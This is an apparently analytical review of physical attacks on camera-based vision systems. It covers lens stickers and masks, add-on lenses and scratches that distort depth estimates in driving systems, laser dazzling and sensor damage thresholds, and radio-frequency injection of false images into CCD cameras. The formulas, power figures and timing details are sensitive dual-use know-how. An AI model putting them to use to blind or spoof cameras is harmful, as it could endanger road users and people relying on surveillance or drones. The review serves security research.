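For their raindrop sticker, Guesmi and colleagues wrote a program that draws each drop as a circle joined to an oval, blurs the picture inside that outline and adds a fish-eye distortion. The program uses a method called Grad-CAM to find the parts of a picture that most influence a classifier, then tries random positions for the drops within those parts. The effect varied widely between classes. With twenty drops, the classifier still recognised 82% of parrots but only 22% of Walker hounds, probably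 because ImageNet contains 120 breeds of dog that are easy to confuse. At the same structural similarity to the clean pictures, the drops caused errors in 65% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 37% for FakeWeather, an earlier attack that draws pixelated rain.

A printed sticker probably would not reproduce these simulated results. The program blurs the scene inside each drop, while a printed mark on a lens adds a soft tint and leaves the scene behind it sharp. Real water might come closer to the simulation because it bends light, unlike ink on a flat film.

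### Optics that need a trigger

*Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations?* (Boloor, Wu and colleagues, 2021) raised two objections to lens stickers. The first is that stickers are visible, a criticism He and colleagues also make. The second is that a sticker affects every picture, so the camera starts failing at once and its owner will soon suspect the lens. The second objection is partly right. With the patch of Zolfi and colleagues, the camera still detects most other objects, but it misses a fifth of them and would fail a routine comparison with a clean camera.

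Boloor and colleagues propose hiding the attack inside the lens. They imagine a dishonest manufacturer or distributor who fits a patterned mask into the aperture. A point of light that is out of focus appears in the picture as a small copy of the aperture's shape, so the mask determines the shape of the blur. Mathematically, the camera records

*z* = *x* ∗ *k*,

where *x* is the sharp picture, *k* is the blur pattern and ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces every point of *x* with a copy of *k*. The trigger is a small printed patch in the scene. The team optimised the patches and the mask in turn, rewarding a chosen wrong label when the patch was present and penalising any loss of accuracy when it was absent.

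The tests covered six pairs of classes drawn from dog, cat and truck. On average, the patch alone produced the chosen label in 31% of pictures, compared with 43.5% when combined with the altered lens. The lens therefore strengthens an attack that already works to some degree, but it noticeably reduces accuracy in normal operation, from 74% to 67% on pictures without a patch. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) call this kind of compromise between effectiveness, stealth and robustness a trilemma.

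The study is entirely simulated, and its optics suggest a serious difficulty. The blur pattern grows with an object's distance from the point where the camera is focused. For an object in perfect focus, the pattern shrinks to a point and the mask has no effect on its shape. Some of the simulated patterns were about 35 pixels wide, so the picture would be clearly out of focus. The mask would also be easy to detect with the right test. Boloor and colleagues propose photographing a calibration image to measure a lens's blur, then checking how closely the blur resembles a smooth bell curve. In their data, this test separated altered lenses from normal ones without error.

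In *Light Lies*, Kim, Kim and Song (2021) put a spatial light modulator into the camera's optics. This electronic component shifts the phase of light by a different amount at each of many points. They placed it where each point corresponds to one level of detail in the picture, from broad shapes to fine texture. It can therefore alter fine texture, which a sticker on the lens cannot. The attack misled a classifier both in simulation and with a real optical system, but it requires the attacker to rebuild the camera.

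### Extra lenses that change apparent distance

Many driving systems use monocular depth estimation, in which a neural network estimates the distance to each point from a single picture. One important clue is size, since a car twice as far away looks half as large. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, exploit this by mounting a small lens a few centimetres in front of the camera. A concave lens makes the car ahead look smaller and so farther away, and a convex lens does the reverse. Their prediction is

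new distance = true distance × *m*₀ / *m*,

where *m*₀ is the size of the car's image without the lens and *m* its size with the lens. A car 10 metres away that appears 20% smaller should seem to be 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 metres away. The attacker needs no knowledge of the neural network for this calculation.

The networks' estimates follow the rule only loosely. In a software test, Zhou and colleagues shrank the part of a picture containing a car to 60% of its size. The estimated distance should have risen from 14.0 to 23.3 metres, but it rose only to 14.8. Enlarging worked better. When a car was magnified three times, its estimated distance fell from 24.7 to 11.4 metres, compared with a predicted 8.2. The networks evidently use other clues as well, perhaps including the road around the car.

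The team then tested real lenses on a phone and on the camera of a prototype autonomous vehicle, with a car 6, 9 or 12 metres away. At 9 metres, concave lenses raised the phone's distance estimate from 9.9 to as much as 13.6 metres, and the vehicle's from 8.6 to as much as 10.9. At 6 metres, the combination that should have had the largest effect lowered the vehicle's estimate from 6.5 to 5.1 metres instead of raising it to the planned 8.8.

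The paper gives an average "error rate" of 11.5% for concave lenses and 29.8% for convex ones. These rates measure deviation from the distance the attacker planned, so a low value is good for the attacker but doesn't show how far the lens moved the estimate. In one case with a weak lens, the planned distance was 9.25 metres and the measured one 8.68, an error of only 6%. The same camera had measured 8.60 metres without any lens, so the lens had moved the estimate by only 0.08 metres. The average for convex lenses also leaves out pictures so blurred that a detector missed the car altogether.

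Zhou and colleagues also show a crash in CARLA, a driving simulator. In that test, they altered the simulator's exact distance values instead of running a depth network. The crash shows what a car may do with a wrong distance, but not that a real lens would produce an error large enough to cause a crash.

Changing the size of the picture can also mislead classifiers. The survey *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023) describes an attack that does this by adjusting the camera's own zoom.

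### Scratches that act only in bright light

He and colleagues also use scratches in the lens or its protective cover to attack distance estimates. A fine scratch is normally invisible in the picture, but when a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines on it, it scatters part of the light into a long streak. The streak is centred on the point along the scratch's line nearest to the lamp. An approaching car's headlights therefore trigger the attack, and the streak falls close to the object whose distance matters.

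The attacker chooses the angle and position of each scratch, so two scratches give four numbers to optimise. In simulations on 892 frames of real driving, the strongest designs made cars appear 32% closer or 36% farther away, both at night. Random scratches shifted the distance estimates by at most 8%. On scenes and vehicles not used in the design, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the network, the lighting and the direction of the shift. Detectors that locate cars in three dimensions were much less affected, shifting by at most 9%.

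For the physical test, He and colleagues mounted two cameras together, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one, and had a car drive towards them. In the strongest case, the car appeared to be 20 metres away through the clean cover and about 26 metres away through the scratched one. Two clean cameras also disagreed by 3% to 6% at night, but the larger shifts were well outside that range. With the car's lights off, the scratched cover changed the estimates by less than 2% on average. This is the best evidence so far for a lens attack that stays dormant until triggered.

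A second camera does not necessarily help. A stereo camera calculates distance by comparing two views, and when the team scratched one side of one, it reported that a surface 21 metres away was only 2 metres away. However, each pattern works only over a limited range of distances and angles, mainly between 15 and 30 metres in the road test. The team has not tested cameras behind a windscreen.

### Current driving models

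These experiments measure errors in single components, and a complete driving system may correct some of those errors or make them worse. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that turn camera images directly into driving decisions, notes that very few researchers have tested such systems in closed loop, where each decision changes what the camera sees next. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions devices attached to sensors only as a possible route for an attacker. Apparently nobody has published a test of a lens attachment on a vision-language driving model.

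### Comparison of the attachments

The strongest physical evidence is for attacks on distance estimates, which also require the least knowledge of the model. Shifting a distance estimate by a quarter probably takes less precision than producing a specific wrong label.

| Work | Optical element | Goal | Knowledge of the model | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Film with coloured dots | Mistake one class for another | Full copy | Real objects, real lens |
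| *The Translucent Patch* | Film with blurred ovals | Miss stop signs, find the rest | Full copy, with some transfer in simulation | Real lens, filming a screen |
| *The Translucent Patch* | Plain colour film | Miss a sign or misread a traffic light | None | Tesla Model X, and a webcam filming a screen |
| Guesmi and colleagues | Film with raindrops | Any wrong class | Full copy | None |
| Boloor and colleagues | Mask inside the lens | Mistake one class for another when a patch is in view | Full copy or a similar model | None |
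| Kim and colleagues | Light modulator inside the camera | Any wrong class | Full copy | Real optical system |
| Zhou and colleagues | Extra lens | Wrong distance | None | Real cars and cameras, simulated crash |
| He and colleagues | Scratches | Wrong distance in bright light | Outputs of a similar model | Real car, real cameras |

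## Blinding a camera with lasers and other bright light

Strong light aimed at a camera wipes out part or all of the picture, whereas a lens attachment changes it slightly and leaves most of it usable. An attacker using light also never has to touch the camera. The temporary loss of image information is called dazzling, and it ends when the light goes off or shortly afterwards. Much stronger light can also damage the image sensor permanently.

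### How a lens concentrates a beam

Lasers dazzle cameras effectively because a laser beam is collimated, meaning its rays are nearly parallel. A lens focuses rays from one direction onto one point on the sensor, so it concentrates the laser's light in a small spot. A white wall may send more light into the lens in total, but that light arrives from many directions, so the lens spreads it over the whole picture.

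A small camera's lens can make the irradiance, the power of the light per unit of area, roughly a million times higher on the sensor than in front of the lens. For example, the lens might have an opening 3 millimetres wide and an f-number (the focal length divided by the width of the opening) of 2. Light spreads slightly as it passes through any opening, an effect called diffraction, so even a perfect lens focuses it to a small spot rather than a point. The spot's diameter is about 2.44 times the wavelength times the f-number. For green light with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, that is 2.44 × 0.55 × 2 = 2.7 micrometres, roughly the width of one pixel. The opening is about 1,100 times as wide as the spot, so its area is about 1.2 million times as large, and the irradiance increases by roughly the same factor.

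Ritt (2019), in *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors*, gives a formula for the irradiance that saturates a pixel:

*E*_sat = *C* · *h* · *c* / (λ · η · *A* · *t*)

Here *C* is the number of electrons the pixel can hold, *h* · *c* / λ is the energy of one photon of wavelength λ, η is the share of photons that free an electron, *A* is the area of the pixel and *t* is the exposure time. In one camera that Ritt tested, a pixel holds 10,500 electrons and η is 63% for blue light, so about 16,700 photons fill it. With pixels 3.45 micrometres wide and an exposure of 8.3 milliseconds, that requires about 7 microwatts per square centimetre at the sensor. Ritt lowers the figure to 5.2 because light from the scene has already partly filled the pixels. If a lens concentrates the beam a million times, about five millionths of a microwatt per square centimetre in front of the lens is enough to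 saturate a pixel, compared with the roughly 100,000 microwatts per square centimetre that direct sunlight delivers.

A laser also keeps much of its strength over distance. The beam of one laboratory laser in Ritt's examples would be only about 5.5 centimetres wide after 100 metres. An LED shines into a much wider cone, and doubling its distance from the camera cuts the light that reaches the lens to a quarter.

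### How the loss spreads across the picture

A single saturated pixel hardly matters, but the saturated area grows with the power of the beam. Diffraction is the first reason. It surrounds the central spot with faint rings, and according to Ritt their average irradiance at a distance *r* from the centre is

*E*(*r*) = *P* · *T* · λ · *F* / (π³ · *r*³),

where *P* is the power entering the lens, *T* is the share of light that passes through the glass and *F* is the f-number. Pixels saturate out to the distance at which *E*(*r*) equals *E*_sat, so the radius of the saturated spot is

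*r* = [*P* · *T* · λ · *F* / (π³ · *E*_sat)]^(1/3).

The formula gives a radius of 80 micrometres, or 23 pixels, for one microwatt of blue light entering the camera described above. Ritt measured 29 pixels. The radius grows with the cube root of the power, so doubling the radius takes eight times the power. *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Stein, Hazan and Stern, 2025) uses the same cube-root rule, which earlier researchers had found in experiments with infrared cameras.

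At higher power, scattering in the lens matters more than diffraction. Every glass surface scatters a little of the light, and this scattered light fades more slowly with distance from the spot than the diffraction rings do. Ritt's measurements with the same camera and a blue laser show the change. All radii are in pixels, and the last column follows from the measured radius and the sensor's resolution of 1,456 by 1,088 pixels.

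| Irradiance at the lens (µW/cm²) | Calculated radius, diffraction only | Calculated radius, scatter only | Measured radius | Share of pixels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.047 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0.06% |
| 0.67 | 23 | 0 | 29 | 0.2% |
| 7.5 | 51 | 72 | 80 | 1.3% |
| 57 | 100 | 176 | 169 | 5.7% |
| 358 | 185 | 372 | 475 | 45% |

The calculation works well in the middle of the range but underestimates the spot at the highest irradiance, possibly because it leaves out reflections between the lens surfaces.

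The share of lost pixels can be a poor measure of the harm. This camera has a narrow field of view of about 11.5 degrees, and a spot with a radius of 169 pixels covers 2.7 degrees. A traffic sign 80 centimetres wide covers 1.5 degrees at 30 metres. If the laser were directly in line with the sign, the spot would hide it completely, although 94% of the picture would still be unsaturated. An object elsewhere in the frame might remain fully visible, so the harm depends on the light's position as well as its power.

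Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots*, measured how the spot grew on two CMOS sensors of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, using a green laser and a fixed exposure of 6 milliseconds. Light had to pass the metal wiring to reach the photodiodes in the first sensor, but not in the second, which was back-illuminated. The saturated area grew as the laser power raised to the exponent 0.73 in the first sensor and 0.66 in the second, so enlarging the area tenfold took about 23 times the power in the first and 33 times in the second. The cube-root rule predicts an exponent of two thirds, because area grows with the square of the radius. Wang and colleagues suspect that the metal wiring scatters additional light.

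They put the irradiance needed to saturate the whole picture at 12 milliwatts per square centimetre for the sensor with the wiring in front and 15 for the back-illuminated one. Both values are above 3 milliwatts, the stated upper end of their experimental range, so the figures may be extrapolations. Ritt's camera had already lost 45% of its pixels at 0.36 milliwatts. Lenses, pixels and exposure times differ so much that a threshold measured on one camera is of little use for predicting another's.

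Reflections and electronic effects can spoil even more of the picture. *Research on Laser Protection at the Fraunhofer IOSB*, by Ritt, Walter and Eberle of the German optics institute, describes an experiment in which French and German researchers aimed a pulsed green laser at a CCD surveillance camera and raised its energy. First a white spot appeared and grew. Then reflections, diffraction and scattering in the lens added a complicated pattern of light, including rings around the spot. At still higher energies, every pixel in the same column as the spot began to saturate, even those the laser did not hit.

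A laser can fill a whole column of the picture because of the way a CCD sensor moves its charge. A full photodiode can spill charge into its surroundings, and the charge from other pixels in that column passes the overloaded area on its way to the output. In the experiment, rapid laser pulses filled the whole column, while slower pulses left only a few separate bright spots along it. At the highest energies, the centre of the saturated area turned from white to grey, so a program that looks only for white pixels would miss the most heavily overloaded part of the picture.

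CMOS sensors do not pass charge from pixel to pixel and are harder to dazzle. Using a red laser, Zhou, Li and colleagues found in *Comparison of 632nm laser dazzling effect on CCD and CMOS image sensors* (2024) that CMOS sensors needed about ten times as much light to saturate as CCD sensors, and that sensors behind a lens needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as bare ones. The lens result makes sense if it refers to saturating the whole sensor, because a wide beam falls directly on every pixel of a bare sensor, whereas behind a lens most pixels receive only scattered light. Otherwise, it would seem to contradict the calculation of how a lens concentrates light.

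### Automatic exposure and recovery

Dazzling also affects areas that the stray light does not reach, because a camera normally uses one exposure setting for the whole frame. When a bright light raises the average brightness, the exposure control shortens the exposure time or lowers the gain. If a pedestrian in the shade has a pixel value of 60 at an exposure of 10 milliseconds, shortening the exposure to 1 millisecond reduces the value to 6, which may be barely distinguishable from noise.

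The saturated spot shrinks much less. Cutting the exposure time to a tenth raises the saturation threshold tenfold, but by the cube-root rule the spot's radius shrinks only to 46% of what it was. Zhou and colleagues found that automatic exposure weakened the dazzling "to a certain extent". Automatic exposure can make an object close to the laser visible again while making a dark object elsewhere disappear. A camera already at its shortest exposure and lowest gain cannot compensate any further.

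When the light goes off, the camera is still using the short exposure, so the next frames are too dark. The exposure control then raises the exposure in steps, because it has to measure the effect of each change before making the next. A very fast control would recover sooner but would make the picture flicker with every passing lamp or shadow. At 30 frames per second, a recovery that takes ten frames lasts a third of a second.

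Light too weak to saturate the sensor can still change the colours in the picture. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) pointed lasers at a camera with an automotive sensor. A red laser raised the red channel's values much more than those of green and blue, and light on one part of the picture also misled the automatic white balance. The researchers then flashed the laser in time with the row-by-row exposure of a CMOS sensor, which produced coloured stripes that could change the apparent colour of a traffic light.

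### Early tests on car cameras

The best-known blinding tests on car cameras are from 2015 and 2016. They used cameras that are now about ten years old or older, from two metres away or less.

In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues tested the MobilEye C2-270 in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. This driver-assistance camera sits behind the windscreen and warns of pedestrians, unintended lane changes and driving too close to the car ahead. Without information about its internal workings, they attacked it with four LED sources and a red laser pointer. They placed the LEDs 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres from the camera, first in complete darkness and then in a room lit to 250 lux, a little dimmer than a typical office.

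In the first experiment, the camera looked at a checkerboard. Petit and colleagues counted how many pixels had each grey value with the light off and with the light on, and then calculated the correlation between the two distributions. A value of 1 means that the distribution of brightness did not change, and a value near zero means that it changed completely. In the second experiment, they replaced the checkerboard with a black curtain, switched the light to full power at once and measured how long the picture stayed disturbed. The ranges in the table cover the four distances at full power:

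| Light source | Correlation in the dark | Correlation at 250 lux | Time disturbed, dark and lit room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet LED, 365 nm | 0.08–0.86 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.6–1.0 s, with no time recorded in 5 of 8 tests |
| White LED | 0.11–0.32 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.4–1.7 s |
| Infrared LED, 850 nm | 0.17–0.91 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.7–5.5 s, with no time recorded in 1 of 8 tests |
| Array of infrared LEDs, 940 nm | 0.07–0.61 | 0.83–0.99 | 1.3–6.0 s |
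| Red laser, 650 nm | 0.15 (one value for all conditions) | | No recovery |

Room light made a large difference in the first experiment. A camera in a bright room already uses a short exposure, so another lamp has to be much stronger to saturate it. Among the LEDs, only the white one strongly changed the checkerboard picture in the lit room, and only from half a metre away. Petit and colleagues report that the laser hid the background regardless of the lighting, though they still describe this as partial blinding. Room light and distance mattered less in the second experiment, probably because the black curtain left the camera at a sensitive setting in both cases.

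The correlation is a crude measure because it ignores where in the picture the brightness changed and whether any object is still recognisable. In the dark, the infrared array at full power seemed to have a much weaker effect at half a metre (0.61) than at two metres (0.07), which is the opposite of what physics predicts. At half power, the effect weakened with distance, as expected. Small differences between sources in this table therefore mean little.

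Most of the 5.3 seconds that Petit and colleagues report for the infrared array is the time for which they left the light on. In one test that they show in detail, with the array half a metre away in the dark, the array was on for about 5 seconds, and the picture returned to normal 0.3 seconds after it went off. The 0.3 seconds is the more useful figure, and a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour covers 11 metres in that time. "No recovery" for the laser means that the camera could not adapt to the beam, and the researchers do not report any lasting damage.

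Petit and colleagues also tested whether the system could still detect vehicles. They played a dashboard video on a tablet in front of the camera and fed the system a simulated speed of 130 kilometres per hour. The system detected the vehicle ahead, but its display went blank when they switched on the laser. They report that several infrared LEDs mounted on a vehicle kept the camera from recognising that vehicle, even though infrared light never blinded the camera completely in the checkerboard tests. They do not say how often they repeated either test, and they ran all their experiments indoors.

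In 2016, researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 tested an automotive camera that faced a calibration board one metre away. They aimed each light either at the board or directly into the lens:

| Light source | Aimed at the board | Aimed at the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Bright LED | Hid the centre of the board | Blinded the whole picture |
| Red laser, 650 nm | Almost no effect | Blinded the whole picture for about 3 seconds |
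| Infrared LED, 850 nm | No effect | No effect |

The first two rows differ because the board reflects light in all directions, so only a tiny part of it enters the lens. The LED lit enough of the board to conceal it, while the laser left only a small bright point. Both sources overwhelmed the camera when aimed directly at it. The team also moved the laser about to imitate an unsteady hand. This too made the picture unusable for recognition, though the brightness rose less because the beam spent less time on each part of the sensor.

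Infrared light of the same wavelength disturbed the 2015 camera for several seconds but had no effect on the 2016 one. The researchers suspected that the 2016 camera had a filter that blocked the light. Both results are weak evidence of how the cameras in current cars would respond.

### Newer sensors, detectors and drones

Many newer car cameras have high-dynamic-range sensors, which can record very dark and very bright areas in the same picture. Some do this by measuring each pixel at both high and low gain. *Real-Time Scene-Adaptive Tone Mapping for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 140 decibels for such a sensor and 70 for an ordinary one. This means the brightest level the high-dynamic-range sensor can record is 10 million times its darkest, compared with about 3,000 times for the ordinary sensor.

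If the whole improvement were at the bright end, the saturation threshold would rise about 3,000 times, and by the cube-root rule the saturated spot would have about one fifteenth of its former radius. Part of the improvement is probably at the dark end, so the gain against lasers would be smaller. The centre of the spot would still saturate easily. A wide dynamic range also does not reduce the scattered light, which lowers the contrast of everything behind it even where no pixel is saturated. These figures are estimates, and there appears to be no published laser test on a high-dynamic-range automotive sensor.

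Measurements of how dazzling affects modern object detectors are also scarce. Saturated area is easy to measure in a laboratory, but it is a poor guide to detection, because a detector can miss an object that is only partly covered or still find one that is half hidden. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the effect in *Blinded by the Beam*. They studied fixed laser patterns, either bright streaks or neon-green circles, and report that these lowered object recognition accuracy and interfered with sensor fusion, in which a vehicle combines camera pictures with lidar measurements. A second type of sensor therefore does not automatically make up for a disturbed camera. However, streaks and circles leave most of the scene visible, so the result concerns partial disturbance more than complete blinding.

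Drones have attracted more practical testing because police and armed forces want ways to stop them. Goyvaerts, Földes and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing laser dazzling effects on UAV cameras and collision avoidance*, tested commercial drones in the laboratory and outdoors. They aimed a green laser from a hand-held weapon frame or from a tripod turned by hand to follow the drone. Their scenarios included surveillance flights, attacks and manoeuvres to avoid obstacles. They describe these as first results and conclude that such drones are potentially vulnerable, but their summary doesn't give a success rate.

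The effect of blinding a drone's camera depends on how the drone uses it. A person steering by the video picture loses their view, while a drone that avoids obstacles with its cameras may no longer detect a tree or a wall. The attacker has to keep the laser on a very small target. *Laser based drone vision disruption* describes a way to do this automatically, using one detector for the drone, another for its camera, and a depth-sensing camera to find the position of both.

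### Permanent damage

A dazzled sensor works normally again once its exposure has adjusted, but a damaged one keeps its defects even in darkness. A continuous laser damages a sensor mainly by heating it. The sensor absorbs the light in a tiny area, and if heat builds up there faster than it can flow away, it can melt or crack the material. The heat can also burn the colour filters and the microscopic lenses above the photodiodes.

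Damaging a sensor takes far more light than dazzling it. Ritt lists damage thresholds that Schwarz and colleagues measured in 2017 with a continuous green laser, most of them between 10 and 100 kilowatts per square centimetre at the sensor. One of the CMOS sensors they tested saturates at about one microwatt per square centimetre under Ritt's conditions, tens of billions of times less. According to Ritt, this sensor could be damaged before it saturates only if the exposure were shorter than a tenth of a trillionth of a second, whereas ordinary cameras use exposures of microseconds to tens of milliseconds.

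The damage thresholds varied considerably between sensors. A colour CCD sensor was damaged at roughly a tenth of the irradiance that a monochrome version withstood, whereas colour made much less difference for the CMOS sensors. Longer exposure lowered the threshold only slowly. For the monochrome CMOS sensor, it fell by about a third when the duration rose from a quarter of a second to 10 seconds. If the heat had accumulated, forty times the duration would have reduced the threshold to a fortieth, so most of the heat evidently flows away into the surrounding silicon.

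Wang and colleagues consider damage difficult to achieve because it often requires powerful lasers with short pulses, which deliver their energy before the heat can escape. The 2016 tests, however, caused damage without a pulsed laser. When the researchers held their red laser within half a metre of the camera for a few seconds, it left a black curve in the picture that only a new sensor could have removed. Such a mark covers far fewer pixels than a dazzling spot, and the rest of the picture may remain usable. Blinding a camera completely therefore takes much less power by dazzling it than by destroying the whole sensor.

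Ritt found in a separate study that a camera's sensor can be safe from damage near a laser and at risk farther away. A lens focuses a narrow beam to a larger spot than it does a wide beam. If a beam fills only a tenth of the width of the lens opening, its spot on the sensor is about ten times as wide as that of a beam that fills the opening, so the same power is spread over about a hundred times the area. As the beam widens with distance, it fills more of the opening, and the spot becomes smaller and more intense. Beyond a certain distance, the beam is wider than the opening, so less of its power enters the lens and the danger decreases.

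Lidar can damage cameras accidentally. Slashdot's *Man Says CES Lidar's Laser Was So Powerful It Wrecked His Camera*, quoting Ars Technica, describes how this happened to Jit Ray Chowdhury, a roboticist, at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas in January 2019. He photographed a car carrying lidar units from the start-up AEye with his $1,998 Sony camera. Every picture he took afterwards showed two bright purple spots with horizontal and vertical lines running from them, even with the lens cap on. AEye's chief executive, Luis Dussan, confirmed that the company's lidars could damage camera sensors through heat, and the company offered to buy Chowdhury a new camera.

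Dussan also said that the lidar was safe for human eyes, but eye-safe light can still damage a camera. According to a Slashdot comment that refers to the original article, the lidar used infrared light at 1,550 nanometres. The front of the eye absorbs this light before it reaches the retina, but a glass lens lets it through to the sensor. Silicon hardly responds at that wavelength, so the heat may have developed in the metal wiring or another layer. The straight lines fit this explanation, because the pixels in a row or column share wires, and one damaged wire can affect them all.

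Another commenter points out that the Sony was a mirrorless camera, which keeps its sensor exposed even between photographs to show a live picture. The cameras on cars also run continuously, and they may spend a long time behind or beside a vehicle with a lidar. The CES evidence is still a single case, with no controlled test. Ars Technica noted that companies such as Waymo and Cruise had been driving lidar-equipped cars on public roads for more than a year, and that it knew of no camera damage from the many photographs people had taken of these cars. Lidars differ in wavelength, power and scanning pattern, so neither observation applies to all of them.

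### Use outside the laboratory

Deliberate blinding was originally a military concern. Ritt and colleagues explain that early anti-sensor weapons used very short laser pulses and that only a few nations had them. By 2014, the researchers considered battery-powered laser pointers the growing threat, because anyone could buy one cheaply and some emitted more than a watt. These pointers shine continuously, so they are better suited to dazzling a camera than to damaging it instantly, as the military systems could.

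Confirmed attacks on cameras are much harder to find than experiments. The most relevant recent case comes from the war in Ukraine. Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like* reports that Russian forces appear to have used blue lasers against drones at the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk since at least November 2025. The apparent aim is to flood a drone's camera with light so its operator cannot see where it is going. The article adds that no public report has definitively confirmed what the beams were. Even if the lasers were meant to blind cameras, their use alone would not show how many drones they stopped, since a drone may miss its target for many other reasons.

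## Electromagnetic injection into CCD cameras

A laser mostly removes information from a picture, whereas electromagnetic injection can also add it. Researchers have used radio-frequency fields to make CCD cameras record text, QR codes, flames and pedestrians that were not in front of the lens. Most of the evidence comes from two papers. Köhler and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in work presented in 2022. *GhostShot*, by Ren and colleagues, added control over brightness and colour.

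### Wiring as an unintended antenna

A radio wave is a rapidly changing electric and magnetic field. When it reaches a wire, the field pushes electrons back and forth, which produces a small alternating voltage. Engineers shape antennas to do this efficiently, but any cable or copper trace on a circuit board does it to some extent. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that have used this effect successfully against phones, smart speakers, drones and medical implants.

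The induced voltage adds to the voltage already on the wire. A small addition changes the measurement on an analogue line but usually has no effect on a digital line, where the receiver only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1. If a camera divides a range of 1 volt into 256 brightness levels, each level is about 4 millivolts wide, and an induced voltage of 40 millivolts shifts a pixel's brightness by about ten levels.

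How much voltage a field induces depends strongly on its frequency. Every conductor has some inductance *L*, which opposes changes in current, and some capacitance *C*, which stores charge. Together they make the circuit resonate at the frequency

*f* = 1 / (2π · √(*L* · *C*)).

At resonance, each cycle of the wave strengthens the existing oscillation, so a weak field can build up a large voltage. For example, a trace about 10 centimetres long has an inductance of roughly 100 nanohenries. Combined with a capacitance of 10 picofarads, it would resonate at about 160 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second). The same field at half or twice that frequency would have much less effect.

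A real camera contains many connected conductors, so Köhler and colleagues considered it too error-prone to calculate their resonances and measured them instead. They placed an antenna 3 centimetres from each of two CCD cameras and stepped through the frequencies from 50 to 5,000 MHz. At each step they compared seven frames recorded during transmission with three normal ones. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, fell below 0.4 for both cameras at their most sensitive frequencies, which were about 150 MHz apart. One camera reacted over a wide range of frequencies and the other only within a narrow one. Both research teams therefore assume that the attacker has already tested another camera of the same model.

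### How a timed signal reaches single pixels

A CCD sensor sends the charge of all its pixels through one output circuit, one at a time, so when a false voltage arrives determines which pixel it changes. For example, a sensor with 800 columns and 500 rows that records 50 frames per second measures 800 × 500 × 50 = 20 million pixels per second. That is one pixel every 50 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), ignoring the short pauses between rows and frames. An attacker who adjusts the strength of the signal every 50 nanoseconds, in the order the camera reads its pixels, can draw a picture.

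Köhler and colleagues describe the resulting brightness *Y* of a pixel as

*Y* = α · (*C*_l + *C*_m),

where *C*_l is the signal from the light, *C*_m is the signal from the attacker and α is the gain. If the light contributes 20 units, the attacker 5 and the gain is 4, the pixel reads 100 instead of 80.

The camera's noise reduction does not reliably remove the injected signal. It compares two measurements of each pixel and cancels only what is the same in both. A 60 MHz signal completes a cycle in 17 nanoseconds, so its voltage usually changes between the two measurements.

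To test whether the CCD design was responsible, Köhler and colleagues repeated the frequency sweep on two CMOS cameras, a webcam and a dome surveillance camera. A few frequencies seemed to disturb the webcam, but the team could not produce an attack at any of them and suspected a faulty connection to the computer. They concluded that the weakness was unique to CCD architecture. Ren and colleagues also saw no similar effect in CMOS cameras.

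That conclusion now looks too strong, because CMOS cameras are not immune. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, describe translucent coloured bands in images from a CMOS camera. *CamPI* (2026) reports successful injection through the power supply of four CMOS cameras and two CCD cameras. The serial readout of CCDs does make precise injection easier.

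### The first injected pictures

Köhler and colleagues attacked two CCD cameras, an industrial colour camera and a surveillance camera of a type found in older security systems and cheap drones. Both sat in a dark, shielded box with the antenna. To rule out interference with the cables and recording equipment, they also transmitted with the cameras switched off, and saw no effect. This check is more convincing for the analogue surveillance camera, because its recording device digitises any voltage on the cable. A digital camera that is switched off sends no picture for interference to disturb.

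The team used only the industrial camera for the remaining experiments. They converted a conference banner into a sequence of signal strengths, one for each pixel, and transmitted the sequence. The camera's picture showed the text and a city skyline, and Google's image recognition service correctly recognized "ACM ASIACCS 2022". In an earlier version of the experiment, the service recognized "Cyber Security Oxford" in an injected logo.

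These pictures show that the attacker can control fine detail, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The scene was black and the camera was at its highest gain, yet the researchers still had to brighten the result to make it clear in print. The letters were also many pixels wide, so they do not prove that every pixel received its intended value. Ren and colleagues criticise the earlier shapes as noisy and rough-edged.

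Timing was the other weakness. Köhler and colleagues assumed an attacker cannot see the camera's output and so does not know when a frame begins. In the example sensor, a signal that starts 8 milliseconds late appears 200 rows too low, and its last 200 rows end up in the next frame. The pattern also drifts if the attacker's pixel rate is wrong, and an error of 0.01% moves it by 40 pixels from one frame to the next.

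A timing error of a single pixel spoils the colours, because the voltage intended for a red pixel then lands on a green one. Köhler and colleagues therefore transmitted only grey pictures, but these still appeared with random colours. Ren and colleagues later solved the timing problem by picking up the camera's stray emissions.

### Barcodes in a lit scene

Disrupting barcode scanning does not require such precise control, because the attacker only has to prevent the software from reading the code. Köhler and colleagues put a cardboard box with two barcodes and a lamp in front of the industrial camera. They transmitted random noise and used exposure times between 20 and 33 milliseconds, chosen to suit a room with artificial light. For each combination of exposure and gain, they recorded 500 normal frames and 500 under attack.

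With the shortest exposure and no gain, the picture was so dark that the software read the barcodes in only about half of the normal frames. Better settings raised the rate to over 99%. The attack worked best at an exposure of 20 milliseconds and a gain of 8.7, where the injected noise reduced the rate to 1%. A person would barely notice the noise.

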